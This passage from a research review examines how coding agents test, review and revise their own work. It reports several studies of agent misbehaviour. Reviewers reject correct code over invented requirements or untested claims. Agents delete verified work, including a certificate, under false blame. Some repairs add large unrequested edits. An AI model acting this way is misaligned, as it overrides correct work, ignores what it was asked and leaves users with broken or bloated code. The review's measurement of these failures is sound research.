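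| Agent and model | Benchmark | Solved without running code | Solved with unrestricted running | Tokens saved without running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63% | 64% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 64% | 67% | 62% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74% | 73% | 14% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Verified | 73% | 75% | 1% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Lite | 7% | 6% | 26% |
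| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Verified | 13% | 14% | 68% |

The two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, solved an average of 1.25 percentage points more of the bugs when they could run code without restriction than when they could not run it. In 21 of the 400 pairs of runs, the agent solved the bug only when it could run code, and in 16 it solved the bug only when it could not. A rough 95% interval for the difference is −2 to +4 points, so a modest benefit remains possible, although later papers cite the 1.25-point figure as evidence that running tests hardly matters.

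The ban was also incomplete. Lin and colleagues told the agents not to run tests and left out the projects' dependencies, but Claude Code still tried to run tests in 34 of its 200 runs and sometimes got a usable result. When they blocked the commands for Claude Code on the Verified tasks, it solved 63%, compared with 67% when it could run them freely. This four-point gap is not statistically significant either, but it is larger than the headline figure.

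These results seem to conflict with the experiments on short programs, where visible tests caught most of the wrong answers. The difference is probably that an agent working on a SWE-bench bug isn't given visible tests like HumanEval's and has to choose or write its own test for the reported problem. Lin and colleagues looked at unsolved bugs on which the agent had run tests after its first edit. The tests had passed at least once in 81% of these cases for Claude Code and in all of them for Codex. A passing test may simply confirm the agent's misunderstanding of the bug.

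Lin and colleagues restricted execution throughout the run, so they did not measure α or β for a separate review. Their result still suggests that permission to run tests would not, on its own, have made Zhai and colleagues' small gain a large one. The saving from not running code also depended on the agent. Claude Code finished in about half the time, while Codex saved almost nothing on the Verified tasks.

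### What a retry gains from the failed attempt

An agent that starts over can keep a record of what went wrong. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, tested four kinds of record on 75 real bugs from Python projects. GPT-5.4 mini attempted each bug six times, and 181 of the attempts failed. For every failure, the researchers restored the original code and ran five retries. One retry had no information about the failure, and the other four each had a different kind of record. Unlike on SWE-bench, the agent could see and run the tests that exposed the bug.

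| Information given to the retry | Passed the bug's tests | Successful retries that failed other tests | Also passed the wider tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 3 of 54 | 28.2% |
| Transcript of the failed attempt | 39.2% | 11 of 71 | 33.1% |
| Lesson written by the model | 37.2% | 3 of 67 | 35.6% |
| Summary of test results | 35.4% | 9 of 64 | 30.4% |
| Lesson and test summary | 39.8% | 16 of 72 | 30.9% |

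All four records raised the success rate over a plain retry, but none of the gains was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A repeat with the larger GPT-5.4 also gave positive but inconclusive results. In an early look at the data, after 46 bugs, the transcript seemed to raise the success rate by 18.6 points (adjusted p = 0.007), but on the remaining 29 bugs it lowered the rate by 5.9 points.

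Judging retries only by the bug's own tests also made some of the records look more helpful than they were. When Ye and colleagues ran the projects' full test suites, retries that had seen the transcript or test summary more often failed tests that the official fix passes, possibly because the agent wrote its patch too narrowly around the failure it had seen. The counts are small, though, and many of the extra failures came from checks on code formatting.

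In Verma's experiment, small models did worse when they saw their failed program than when they started over. Ye and colleagues found no such penalty, perhaps because their agent often gave up without changing anything. It edited no Python file in 31% of the plain retries, compared with 14% when it had the transcript. Among retries that edited a file the official fix also changes, the success rates were close, at 44% and 46%. The transcript seems to have helped mainly by making the agent more likely to edit something, and it might help less if the agent were allowed more than the experiment's limit of eight responses.

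In a follow-up, saying only that the last attempt had failed changed the success rate by +3.2 points for the smaller model and −7.1 points for the larger one, but neither change was significant. The smaller model's success rate was 12.2 points higher with the transcript than with the notice, the only significant result among twelve planned comparisons. Telling an agent its work is wrong without showing how may therefore achieve little.

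Because every retry followed a known failure, none of this measures what happens to correct work.

### Reviewing the session instead of the patch

An agent can also review a finished session and suggest changes to its own setup so that later tasks go better. In *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) studied /retro, a set of instructions for this kind of review. The agent proposes additions such as a note on how to run the project's tests or an automatic check on new code, and leaves the patch unchanged.

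Claude Code, running Opus 5.5, reviewed its sessions on 30 SWE-bench Verified issues and made 125 proposals. Treude and Baltes traced 101 of them to something that had happened in the session. Another 19 recommended a practice regardless of what had happened, and 18 of those concerned linting, which automatically checks code for style and common mistakes. The instructions for /retro treat a project without linting as "a finding", so the agent had something to report even when the lack of linting had caused no trouble in the session. Only nine of 38 proposed automatic checks could have reported a failure in the environment where the agent worked.

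The researchers tested 12 changes on other issues from the same projects, running five fresh sessions with each change and five without it. They chose issues where the original problem could come up again, which favours the changes. Even so, most of the sessions without the change ran into that problem in only seven of the 13 tests.

Two of those seven changes eliminated the repeated work. For SymPy, the agent had wasted time on a test program that was not installed, and a one-line note naming the right command stopped this in all five sessions. For the astronomy library Astropy, a list of three tests that failed before any edit saved the agent from investigating them again. A third change reduced the repeated work from five sessions to two, although the fault it was designed to repair never came up. The other four made no difference, because the failures in the later sessions were not on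 the agent's lists.

Some changes created extra work for the agent. One list of failures for Sphinx included an instruction to treat any failure not on it as the result of the agent's own edits. On an unrelated issue, the agent then compared the edited code with the original in four of five sessions. It had done so in none without the list, and the median session time rose from 82 to 245 seconds. The useful SymPy note also had a line asking for lint checks before finishing. The agent ran them in every session, and the median time rose from 88 to 156 seconds. In all 13 tests, the number of sessions that solved the task changed by at most one.

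## Recorded runs of agents checking their own work

Most coding agents test their work before they finish, even without being asked. A recording of a run shows which checks the agent made and their results. It normally doesn't show whether the code was correct when the agent checked it, because the hidden tests score only the final version. For *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) went back and also scored the first complete draft in each run.

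### What the agents' checks caught

Ten models attempted the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1 three times each. Their harness gave them a terminal and did not tell them to test anything before finishing. Three language models, one of which was also among the ten tested, acted as judges. They read each recording without seeing the final score and marked the command that produced the first complete draft. They also decided whether the agent's first round of checks on that draft exposed an error, found none or gave no usable result. The researchers replayed the agent's commands through the marked one in a fresh environment and ran the official tests. This gave a valid score for 98% of the drafts they replayed.

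In one run, the agent had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a language whose compiler checks every step of a proof. Its draft was complete but contained a mistake, so it failed when replayed. The agent then compiled the proof, read the error message, corrected the faulty step and compiled again successfully. Luo and colleagues count this as an error that the agent caught and repaired.

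The agents checked 99.5% of their complete drafts. On average, the first round of checks exposed an error in 61.4% of the wrong drafts, and the agents repaired 49.4% of the errors they had caught. When a check reported an error, the draft was wrong 92.7% of the time. A check that found no error was much less informative, because only 51.5% of the drafts that passed were right.

| Model | First draft right | Wrong drafts caught | Caught errors repaired | Clean checks on right drafts | Final answer right |
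|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 29.8% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3% | 66.0% | 32.7% | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 63.4% | 55.0% | 54.1% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 67.9% | 55.8% | 77.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 67.3% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 64.2% | 78.7% |
| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 51.5% | 57.3% |

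The stronger models caught a smaller share of their wrong drafts but repaired far more of the errors they caught. Their catch rate was probably lower because weaker models make more errors that any test run exposes, such as crashes. A stronger model's wrong draft more often runs without an error message but does the wrong thing.

The 51.5% figure depends on how few first drafts were correct as well as on how accurate the checks were. Suppose an agent gets 80% of its drafts right and its checks are as accurate as the average here. About 90% of its clean results would be for correct drafts, but only a little over 60% of its error reports would be for wrong ones. The 92.7% figure therefore doesn't show that an agent whose drafts are usually correct can safely act on every error report.

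Two details of the classification affect how to read the 61.4%. First, an error counts as caught if the output of the check clearly contradicts the task, even if the agent overlooks it. In some of the failed repairs, the agent may therefore never have noticed the problem, so the figures don't cleanly separate detection from correction. Second, the judges classified only the first round of checks. GPT-5.5's score rose by 29.4 points between first draft and final answer, but errors caught in the first round and then repaired account for only about 19 of those points. It must have corrected many of the other errors after a first check that found nothing wrong.

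Agents can also submit wrong code that passes their own checks. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) observed this in programs for finite element analysis, which simulates physical structures by dividing them into small pieces. It examined 249 submissions that had failed an independent evaluation to find out what was wrong with the agents' checks. Because all 249 had failed, they don't show how often code that passes an agent's own checks is correct.

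### Why the rise in accuracy is not the effect of a review pass

Across the ten models, accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 points from first draft to final answer. That is far more than any review pass achieved on SWE-bench Verified, but the two kinds of experiment start at different stages of the work. In the Coq example, the judges marked the draft as complete before the agent had compiled its proof or declared the work finished. An added review pass begins later, after the agent has fixed whatever its ordinary testing reveals.

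Both kinds of experiment included GPT-5.5. On TerminalBench, it corrected at least 58% of its wrong first drafts before the end of the run. When Zhai and colleagues had it review patches it had already finished, it repaired 8.6% of the wrong ones. The tasks also differed, and Zhai and colleagues did not let it run tests, so the difference between starting from a draft and starting from a finished patch explains only part of the gap.

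Luo and colleagues also had no comparison group of agents that worked without checking. An agent that expects to test its code can start with a rough draft, but it might write more carefully if it couldn't test. This seems to have happened to some extent in Lin and colleagues' experiment, where two commercial agents fixed nearly as many bugs when told not to run project code. Some of the 25.4 points therefore come from ordinary drafting that the agent had put off until after its first complete version.

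The position of the mark, which shows where the draft ended, is another source of error. The three judges agreed exactly on it in 74% of runs, and a majority vote settled most of the rest. On 20 recordings with hand-corrected labels, the judges were right 77% to 87% of the time, but that test covered only whether a draft existed and what the check found. If the judges placed some marks too early, the official tests scored unfinished work as wrong drafts, which makes the rise look larger than it was.

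Luo and colleagues emphasise that the share of caught errors an agent repaired correlated at 0.98 with its final score. In their figures, first-draft accuracy correlated equally strongly with final score. Strong models write better drafts and make better repairs, so the repair correlation does not show that improving repair alone would raise the final score by a similar amount.

### Do agents that test more solve more?

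Hard tasks lead to both longer runs and more failures, which makes it difficult to tell from recordings whether extra work helps. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) therefore compared agents on the same tasks, using 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. On any given task, however, the agents that succeeded tended to take more steps than those that failed, averaging 44.0 steps compared with 39.6. Task difficulty seems to largely explain why long runs fail more often.

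That task-by-task comparison covers only run length. For testing, Mehtiyev and Assunção compared each agent's overall habits with its overall score. Agents that spent a larger share of their steps running tests or scripts to reproduce the bug generally solved more tasks (correlation 0.50). Differences in the underlying models' ability could explain this pattern, but task difficulty could not, since all the agents faced the same tasks. In a closer look at six agents, the strong ones spent 35% to 37% of their steps on such checks and the weak ones 12% to 19%, regardless of the size of the fix.

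The agents that spent the largest and smallest shares of their steps on checks had almost the same score. One, built on Claude Opus 4.5, spent 39.3% of its steps on checks and solved 79.2% of the tasks. The other, built on ByteDance's Doubao, spent 0.1% and solved 78.5%. Testing is not necessary for a good score on this benchmark, although the second agent might have done better with more of it.

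Mehtiyev and Assunção also looked at 12 tasks that no agent solved, even though each needed a change of at most ten lines in one file. The best agents found the right file every time, and their patches passed their own tests. In ten of the tasks, the agent misjudged where or how broadly to make the change. In one, the plotting library Matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution on some screens and then saved the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again each time the figure was saved and reloaded. The official fix restores the original value before saving. The best agent instead edited four files, trying to stop the doubling on the screen. More tests based on the same understanding of the bug would probably not have exposed the mistake. In another of the 12 tasks, the agent wrote the correct fix and then abandoned it.

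Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, found no consistent benefit from a late check in 2,500 runs on the same 500 tasks. They looked for test commands among the last five actions of each run, after the final edit to the source code. Such a command was missing in 63.2% of the successful runs and 58.2% of the failed ones. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, missing checks were instead more common in failed runs. The search would have missed a check that came earlier or used an unfamiliar command.

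#### Changing how much the agent tests

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by changing the instructions but not the model or tasks. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, asked two models to write new test files and told two others not to. They compared the results with public recordings of the same models running under the normal instructions.

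| Model | New instruction | Solved before, of 500 | Solved after, of 500 | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Do not write tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Do not write tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in the number of tasks solved was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 went from writing test files on 2.4% of tasks to nearly all of them, but its total stayed the same because it solved 27 new tasks and failed 27 it had solved before. Many of those changes are probably normal variation between runs, since each model attempted each task only once under each instruction. For Kimi, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2, so giving up the tests may have done some harm, though it also cut input tokens by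 about half.

The experiment tested only the effect of writing new test files. Agents told not to write them could still run the project's existing tests or try a line of code in the terminal. Some of the public recordings came from slightly different versions of the software.

The content of the test files helps explain why writing them made so little difference. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 statements that print a value and only 5 that compare a result with a condition. The other models that regularly wrote tests also printed more than they compared. A failed comparison stops the program with an error, but a wrong printed value helps only if the model detects the error. Printing can also help agents understand unfamiliar code, which may be why they do it so much.

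### Training a model to revise its answers

Luo and colleagues' figures suggest that training should teach models to catch more errors and repair more of those they catch. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) showed why the simplest method, training on recorded corrections, can fail. It tested Gemini models that are now obsolete, and they reviewed their work only by reading it.

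After training on pairs of wrong and right programs, a model repaired 59.8% of a fixed set of faulty programs from an older model, up from 47.3%. But when it reviewed its own HumanEval drafts, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, because the training had taught it to repair errors unlike the ones it now made. In a similar experiment on mathematics, adding training examples in which a right answer stayed right taught the model to leave every answer unchanged, right or wrong.

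Their own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and receives a reward for correct answers. The model answers, reviews its answer and answers again. Rewarding correct answers alone did not teach it to revise, because it could do just as well in training by perfecting the first answer and never changing it. SCoRe therefore starts with a stage that improves the second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would write. The next stage trains both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

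bonus = k × (score of second answer − score of first answer)

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so the bonus is k for a fix, −k for a regression, and 0 if the answer stays right or wrong.

| Model on HumanEval | First answer right | Second answer right | Fixes, share of all tasks | Regressions, share of all tasks | α | β | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 17% | 9% | 65% |
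| After SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% | 32% | 6% | 85% |

Training nearly doubled the repair rate and reduced the breakage rate. The first answers did not improve, so the whole gain on HumanEval came from the revision.

The same effort might still be better used to train the model to answer correctly the first time. Kumar and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems. SCoRe's accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first answer to 64.4% on the second, while a model trained only to answer once reached 61.8%, so learning to revise gave an advantage of 2.6 points. Revision also helped when the number of answers was held equal. With 32 answers per problem, a majority vote among independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half the answers as drafts and half as revisions raised it by 10.5.

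### Learning from a stronger model that takes over the draft

Luo and colleagues designed their training method to address the same mismatch between the errors in a model's training data and the errors it makes. A smaller model, the student, works on a task until it has a complete draft. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, then takes over in the same terminal with the same history. The researchers instruct it to check the draft against the original requirements, repair any real fault and check again. They keep only the runs that end with a correct solution and delete the extra instructions from the records. They then train the student to reproduce what the stronger model did after taking over.

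For comparison, they trained the same students on complete runs by GLM-5.2, using the same tasks and the same number of examples.

| Student model | Benchmark | Before training | Complete GLM-5.2 runs | GLM-5.2 takes over the student's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | TerminalBench 2.1 | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | TerminalBench 2.1 | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | TerminalBench 2.1 | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
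| Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | SWE-bench Verified | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

The trained students scored 9.7 to 16.9 points higher than the untrained students on TerminalBench, but those gains include everything they learned from several thousand examples by a better model. Comparing them with students trained on complete runs removes most of the benefit of learning from a better model and leaves a difference of 4.5 to 8.6 points. This comparison still changes two things at once, because one group learned from the whole run and the other only from the part after the draft.

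Another experiment with the 9-billion-parameter student varied only which model wrote the drafts. Every student learned only from GLM-5.2's work after the draft. Accuracy was 33.3% when the student had written the drafts itself and 29.2% when GLM-5.2 had written them. Drafts from two other Qwen models gave results in between. This supports the idea that a model learns best from its own mistakes, although each figure comes from only three runs of the 89 tasks, and results varied by several points between runs.

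The training improved first drafts as well as checking. Luo and colleagues applied their replay method to the trained students and found that first drafts had improved by an average of 5.5 points, even though the students had never trained on writing them. The net gain after the first draft had grown by 7.2 points. The average advantage over training on complete runs was 7.1 points, of which only about 3 arose after the first draft and the rest came from better first drafts. Regressions stayed below 2% of all runs for each student, so the improvement after the draft did not depend on many risky edits.

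On tasks that all versions could solve, the trained students needed 12% to 36% fewer turns than before training and slightly to moderately fewer tokens in total. But they generated 2.6 to 4.1 times as many output tokens, which providers usually charge more for than input tokens. Giving the untrained student the same checking instructions while it works would be cheaper, but Luo and colleagues' comparisons don't show how much of the gain that would achieve.

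### Learning to predict what code will do

When running code is slow or impossible, a model can try to work out the result by following the program step by step. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, trained models to do this, first on written explanations of real program runs and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct output predictions. They then had the models use these predictions to review their own programs. The model writes a program, predicts its output on each example in the problem without seeing the expected answer, and then compares its prediction with that answer. It then either submits the program or writes a new version.

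In one problem, the program had to decide whether a person typing a given string could produce another string by pressing Backspace in place of some letters. The first version did not account for pressing Backspace before anything had been typed. The model predicted that this version would answer "NO" to all four examples. It compared this prediction with the expected answers, which were "YES" for the first and last examples, and found the missing case.

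Maimon and colleagues tested the method on 282 programming-contest problems using CWM, an open-weight coding model. The results below are average success rates on hidden tests.

| Version of CWM | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Trained to predict and solve, first program | 57.8% |
| Trained only to solve, one program | 60.8% |
| Trained to predict and solve, after review with predicted outputs | 63.2% |
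| Trained to predict and solve, after review with real outputs | 65.3% |

The review fixed 10.4% of all programs and broke 5.0%, which gives an α of about 25%, a β of about 9% and a break-even accuracy of about 74%. Revision therefore raised this model's accuracy by 5.4 points from first program to last. But its first programs were worse than those of the model trained only to solve problems, so its final advantage over that model was only 2.4 points, and 1.3 points on a second set of contest problems. Replacing the predictions with real outputs added only another 2.1 points on the first set.

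The example tests that guided the review missed most of the regressions. The review broke 5.0% of programs as measured by the hidden tests, but only 1.2% as measured by the example tests. A revision can pass every example test and still fail on an unusual case that the earlier version handled correctly.

The same review procedure lowered the success rate of models without this training, by 4.8 points for the standard CWM and 10.6 points for Qwen3-32B. The researchers read some of the runs and found that the models often predicted the wrong output and ignored the feedback.

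Even after training, the model was more accurate when it wrote ten independent programs and submitted the one it predicted would pass the most examples than when it repeatedly revised a program. Maimon and colleagues suspect that revision keeps the model close to its first idea, as Verma found with failed programs. Revision took less computation, however, since the model wrote or reviewed only about three versions on average before submitting one.

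## Experiments that start from correct work

If every draft is correct before the review, the review has nothing to fix, and any program that fails afterwards is a regression. Such an experiment measures only the breakage rate, β, so it cannot show whether a review is worthwhile overall. But researchers can give the same correct programs to different reviewers and vary only the instruction or the evidence. Gao and colleagues found this way that outdated error reports lead models to break working code.

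The correct programs usually come from a benchmark rather than from the model reviewing them. A benchmark includes programs the model could not have written, and these are probably harder for it to judge than its own correct drafts, which solve problems it was able to solve. These experiments may therefore give a higher β than real self-review would. Also, if a supposedly correct program has a fault that no test covers and the reviewer finds it, the experiment counts this as a false alarm.

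### Asking for an explanation and a fix

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen measured how often models reject correct programs. They used more than 700 tasks from three benchmarks, with one correct and one buggy program per task. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the programs without running them. The shortest prompt asked only whether the program met the requirement. A longer one added a request for an explanation, and the longest also asked for a corrected program if the answer was no.

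GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval programs when it gave only a verdict, 58.5% when it also had to explain, and 73.2% when it also had to supply a fix. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at the same rate but rose only to 36.0%. For most of the models, the longest prompt also led them to accept fewer buggy programs, so it seems to have made them stricter in general rather than more accurate.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of the explanations for these rejections. Nearly half (48.2%) were claims that the logic was wrong, often without an input on which the program would fail. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that was not in the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

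Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models, most of them small and fast, and found serious faults in the original test material. One of the three benchmarks was MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. Its checking code defined the tests but never ran them, and its 533 pairs of programs covered only 91 different tasks. Farrag checked every program against stronger tests, removed those with doubtful labels and added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks. This left 424 programs labelled correct and 612 labelled buggy. The table shows the share of programs labelled correct that the models rejected.

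| Programs and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Replication, same programs and scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Replication, audited programs | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Replication, after correcting more labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

On the same programs, the newer models raised about a third as many false alarms as the original five. Better models are a likely reason, but Farrag also used different settings and accessed the models differently than in the original study.

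The longer prompt, which asked for an explanation and a fix, still raised false rejections on the audited programs, by 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.0 to 6.7). The share of buggy programs that the models accepted hardly changed, falling from 1.0% to 0.8% on the audited labels. The longer prompt did give the developer a diagnosis and a repair to try.

Models varied widely in how often they rejected correct programs. With the longest prompt, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 5.2% of the audited correct programs and GPT-6 Luna rejected 27.4%. Claude Opus 5.5, which Farrag tested separately, rejected 3.8%, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. Farrag also cites Mahmud's study of hardware code, in which twelve current models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct designs. Chance also played a part, since 28 of the 167 rejections of correct programs that Farrag sampled a second time became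 acceptances.

### False alarms about real faults

Some faulty programs had passed the audit. One task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the supposedly correct program returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7.

Farrag examined all 135 audited programs that were labelled correct but rejected by at least one reviewer under the longest prompt. Of these, 77 had a real defect, 29 were ambiguous, 23 had no defect that Farrag could find, and 6 kept their earlier classification. The reviewers had not simply been lucky, since at least one had already identified 29 of the 39 defects that this check newly confirmed.

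In total, Farrag found defects in 79 programs that had passed the audit. Removing them and correcting a few other labels produced the 3.7% and 5.9% in the table. The change is large because most of the apparent false alarms were rejections of these programs. In 406 cases, reviewers rejected an audited "correct" program and supplied a usable fix, and in 285 of those cases the program had a real defect. Reviewers rejected the defective programs about 60% of the time and the remaining ones about 6%.

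The corrected rates may be slightly too low. Farrag looked for faults mainly in rejected programs, so a faulty program that every reviewer accepted would still count as correct. In 29 of the defective programs, the only fault occurs at a numeric limit, such as a number too large for the program to store. A team that does not care about such faults would count these programs as correct, which would make the false-rejection rates 5.0% and 8.7%.

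At the corrected rates, if 10% of submissions were buggy, 34.7% of the submissions rejected under the longest prompt would be correct. If 30% were buggy, that share would fall to 12.1%.

### What happened when the fixes replaced correct code

Farrag ran the 406 fixes that reviewers had proposed for programs labelled correct, to see what acting on a false alarm would do. Of these, 335 passed the tests, 50 failed and 21 would not run, so 17.5% broke the program or left it unusable. Most of the 21 had changed a method's name or the type of value it returned, which would also cause problems in a real project, where other code depends on both.

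Excluding the programs later shown to be defective raises the share from 17.5% to 28.9% (35 of 121 fixes; 95% interval 14% to 44%). The increase makes sense because the excluded edits were mostly sound repairs of real faults. The 17.5% figure therefore understates the risk of acting on a truly false alarm.

As a rough estimate from these counts, applying every proposed fix would break about 1.7% of the correct programs and repair about 92% of the buggy ones, so break-even accuracy would be about 98%. This estimate is far too favourable to self-review because the buggy programs were short functions with clear requirements, mostly with planted faults, and a coding agent's remaining errors are much harder to repair. With the same β and the 8.6% repair rate that GPT-5.5 achieved on its own SWE-bench patches, break-even would be about 84%.

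### A coding agent that tested its own rewrite

Farrag also gave the reviewers the results of running each task's examples. This lowered false rejections by 1.5 points on the audited programs and by 0.4 points after the label corrections, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Passing an example doesn't rule out a fault on other inputs, so a suspicious reviewer may reasonably still object.

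An agent with terminal access could also run the program on the input it suspects. To see whether one would, Farrag had OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-6.2 Astra, review 300 of the HumanEval programs with permission to run Python. The agent ran commands in 171 reviews. In 168 of them, it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that. It ran the submitted program in one review, and in the other two, every attempt to run code failed.

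A successful test of the rewrite doesn't show that the original was wrong. All 171 of these reviews ended in a rejection. The agent accepted none of the buggy programs, but it rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct, or 18.2%. The six reviewers that could only read the code had rejected an average of 8.8% of correct programs on HumanEval. Access to a terminal may not explain the difference, since GPT-6 Luna, from the same company, had rejected 16.8% without any tools. The result does show that an agent allowed to run code may still not test the claim it is making.

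### When someone wrongly blames finished work

An instruction to find and fix the bugs implies that there are bugs. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *YOU'RE RIGHT, LET ME FIX IT*, tested an extreme case, in which someone blames correct work for a problem it did not cause. Their benchmark contains 365 tasks in areas such as coding, server operations, file management and banking. Every scored run reaches a verified correct state before the accusation.

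In one task, an infrastructure leader blames an approved security certificate for an error and asks the agent to sort it out. No replacement certificate exists, so removing this one makes secure connections to the site fail. After the agent stops, the researchers attempt 60 such connections and count the failures. Other tasks have similar fixed checks, and any failure counts as damage.

Across 14 models working in Claude Code, the share of runs that caused damage ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax M2.7. The average was about 37% over all tasks and 28% for coding. Some agents did harm even though they understood the situation. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the certificate after acknowledging that nothing could replace it.

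These figures do not estimate β for an ordinary review. The accusations asserted a fault, in many cases with pressure from someone senior, whereas a neutral request to check leaves open whether a fault exists. Mao and colleagues also deliberately kept the facts that would disprove the accusation out of the agent's reach, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. A code reviewer can usually look for the evidence itself, and can often settle the question by comparing the code with the task or by running it.

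#### Self-doubt

In the tasks closest to self-review, an unfounded doubt comes from notes presented as the agent's own rather than from an accuser. In one task, the agent has correctly set how long a server keeps stored data before fetching it again, but the notes include a question about whether users are getting old information. A request to wrap up then gives the agent a chance to act on the doubt. The table combines the shares of runs that ended in damage across all 14 models.

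| How the doubt reaches the agent | Runs with damage |
|---|---|
| Its own notes, with no accuser | 18.3% |
| A mild challenge from a user | 31.0% |
| Direct blame | 42.5% |
| Blame, then a stronger message after the agent replies | 46.6% |

Self-doubt led to damage less than half as often as direct blame, but 18.3% of runs is still a lot for work that was already correct. The four rows contain different tasks, so the accusation may not account for the whole difference. The benchmark also has no condition in which a user only asks the agent to check correct work, so it can't separate the effect of the planted doubt from the effect of asking the agent to look again.

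#### Work the agent has just built

In about half the tasks, the agent inherits correct work along with a saved record of the reasons for it. In the others, it builds and verifies the work itself, then receives the accusation in the same session. Agents damaged the work somewhat more often when they had just built it, and the difference was largest for several of the stronger models.

| Model | Damage to inherited work | Damage to work just built |
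|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.4% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.9% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8% | 51.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 62.8% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.6% | 51.1% |
| All 14 models | 34.6% | 38.5% |

For 13 of the 14 models, the agents used the supporting evidence less when they had just produced the work. A written record may be easier to rely on than reasons scattered through a conversation. However, the two groups consist of different tasks, and the damage was slightly less severe on average for new work, so the overall difference is weak evidence.

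This result is surprising given Khullar and colleagues' finding that models are too lenient toward their own failing patches in the same conversation. Both findings could hold if models overrate their work until someone objects and then abandon it too readily. In that case, the wording of a review request would matter a great deal, as it did in Zhang's tests.

Mao and colleagues reduced the damage by telling agents to present new, checkable evidence before they deleted or reversed verified work. With GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3 in four harnesses, the share of damaged runs fell from 41.9% to 13.2%. But every accusation in the benchmark was false, so the experiment could not measure how often the rule would stop an agent from making a needed repair.

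### Changes that nobody asked for

A review can make the work worse through unrequested changes, even if every test still passes. The agent might add a check for inputs that never occur, rearrange a calculation that was already right, or change what the program returns in an unusual case. A person then has to read the extra lines, and anyone who changes the code later has to work around them.

To identify such edits, researchers need to know how small the change could have been. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small faults in each of 400 correct Python functions. No correct repair touched more than two lines, and the rest of each function was right. They measured the extra editing as:

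excess = distance(faulty program, model's version) − distance(faulty program, known fix)

The distance is roughly the share of the function's words and symbols that changed. When models were simply asked to fix the function, the excess averaged 0.195 across 50 combinations of model and setting, so a typical successful repair changed almost a fifth of the function unnecessarily.

One function's only fault was an off-by-one boundary. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input validation, type conversion, handling for missing values and a new resampling step. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. Across 20 models given this function, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

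Extra editing also occurred with strong models and easy bugs. GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort repaired 82.3% of the functions, but its excess editing was more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. List-slice boundary faults were the easiest to repair in the published breakdown and led to the most unnecessary changes. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model can treat a tiny fault of this kind as a sign of wider problems, such as missing input checks, and so treat the rest of the function as unreliable.

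They also inspected 100 repairs with high excess. Of those they could classify, 82.3% contained unnecessary edits, and the rest were valid alternative fixes.

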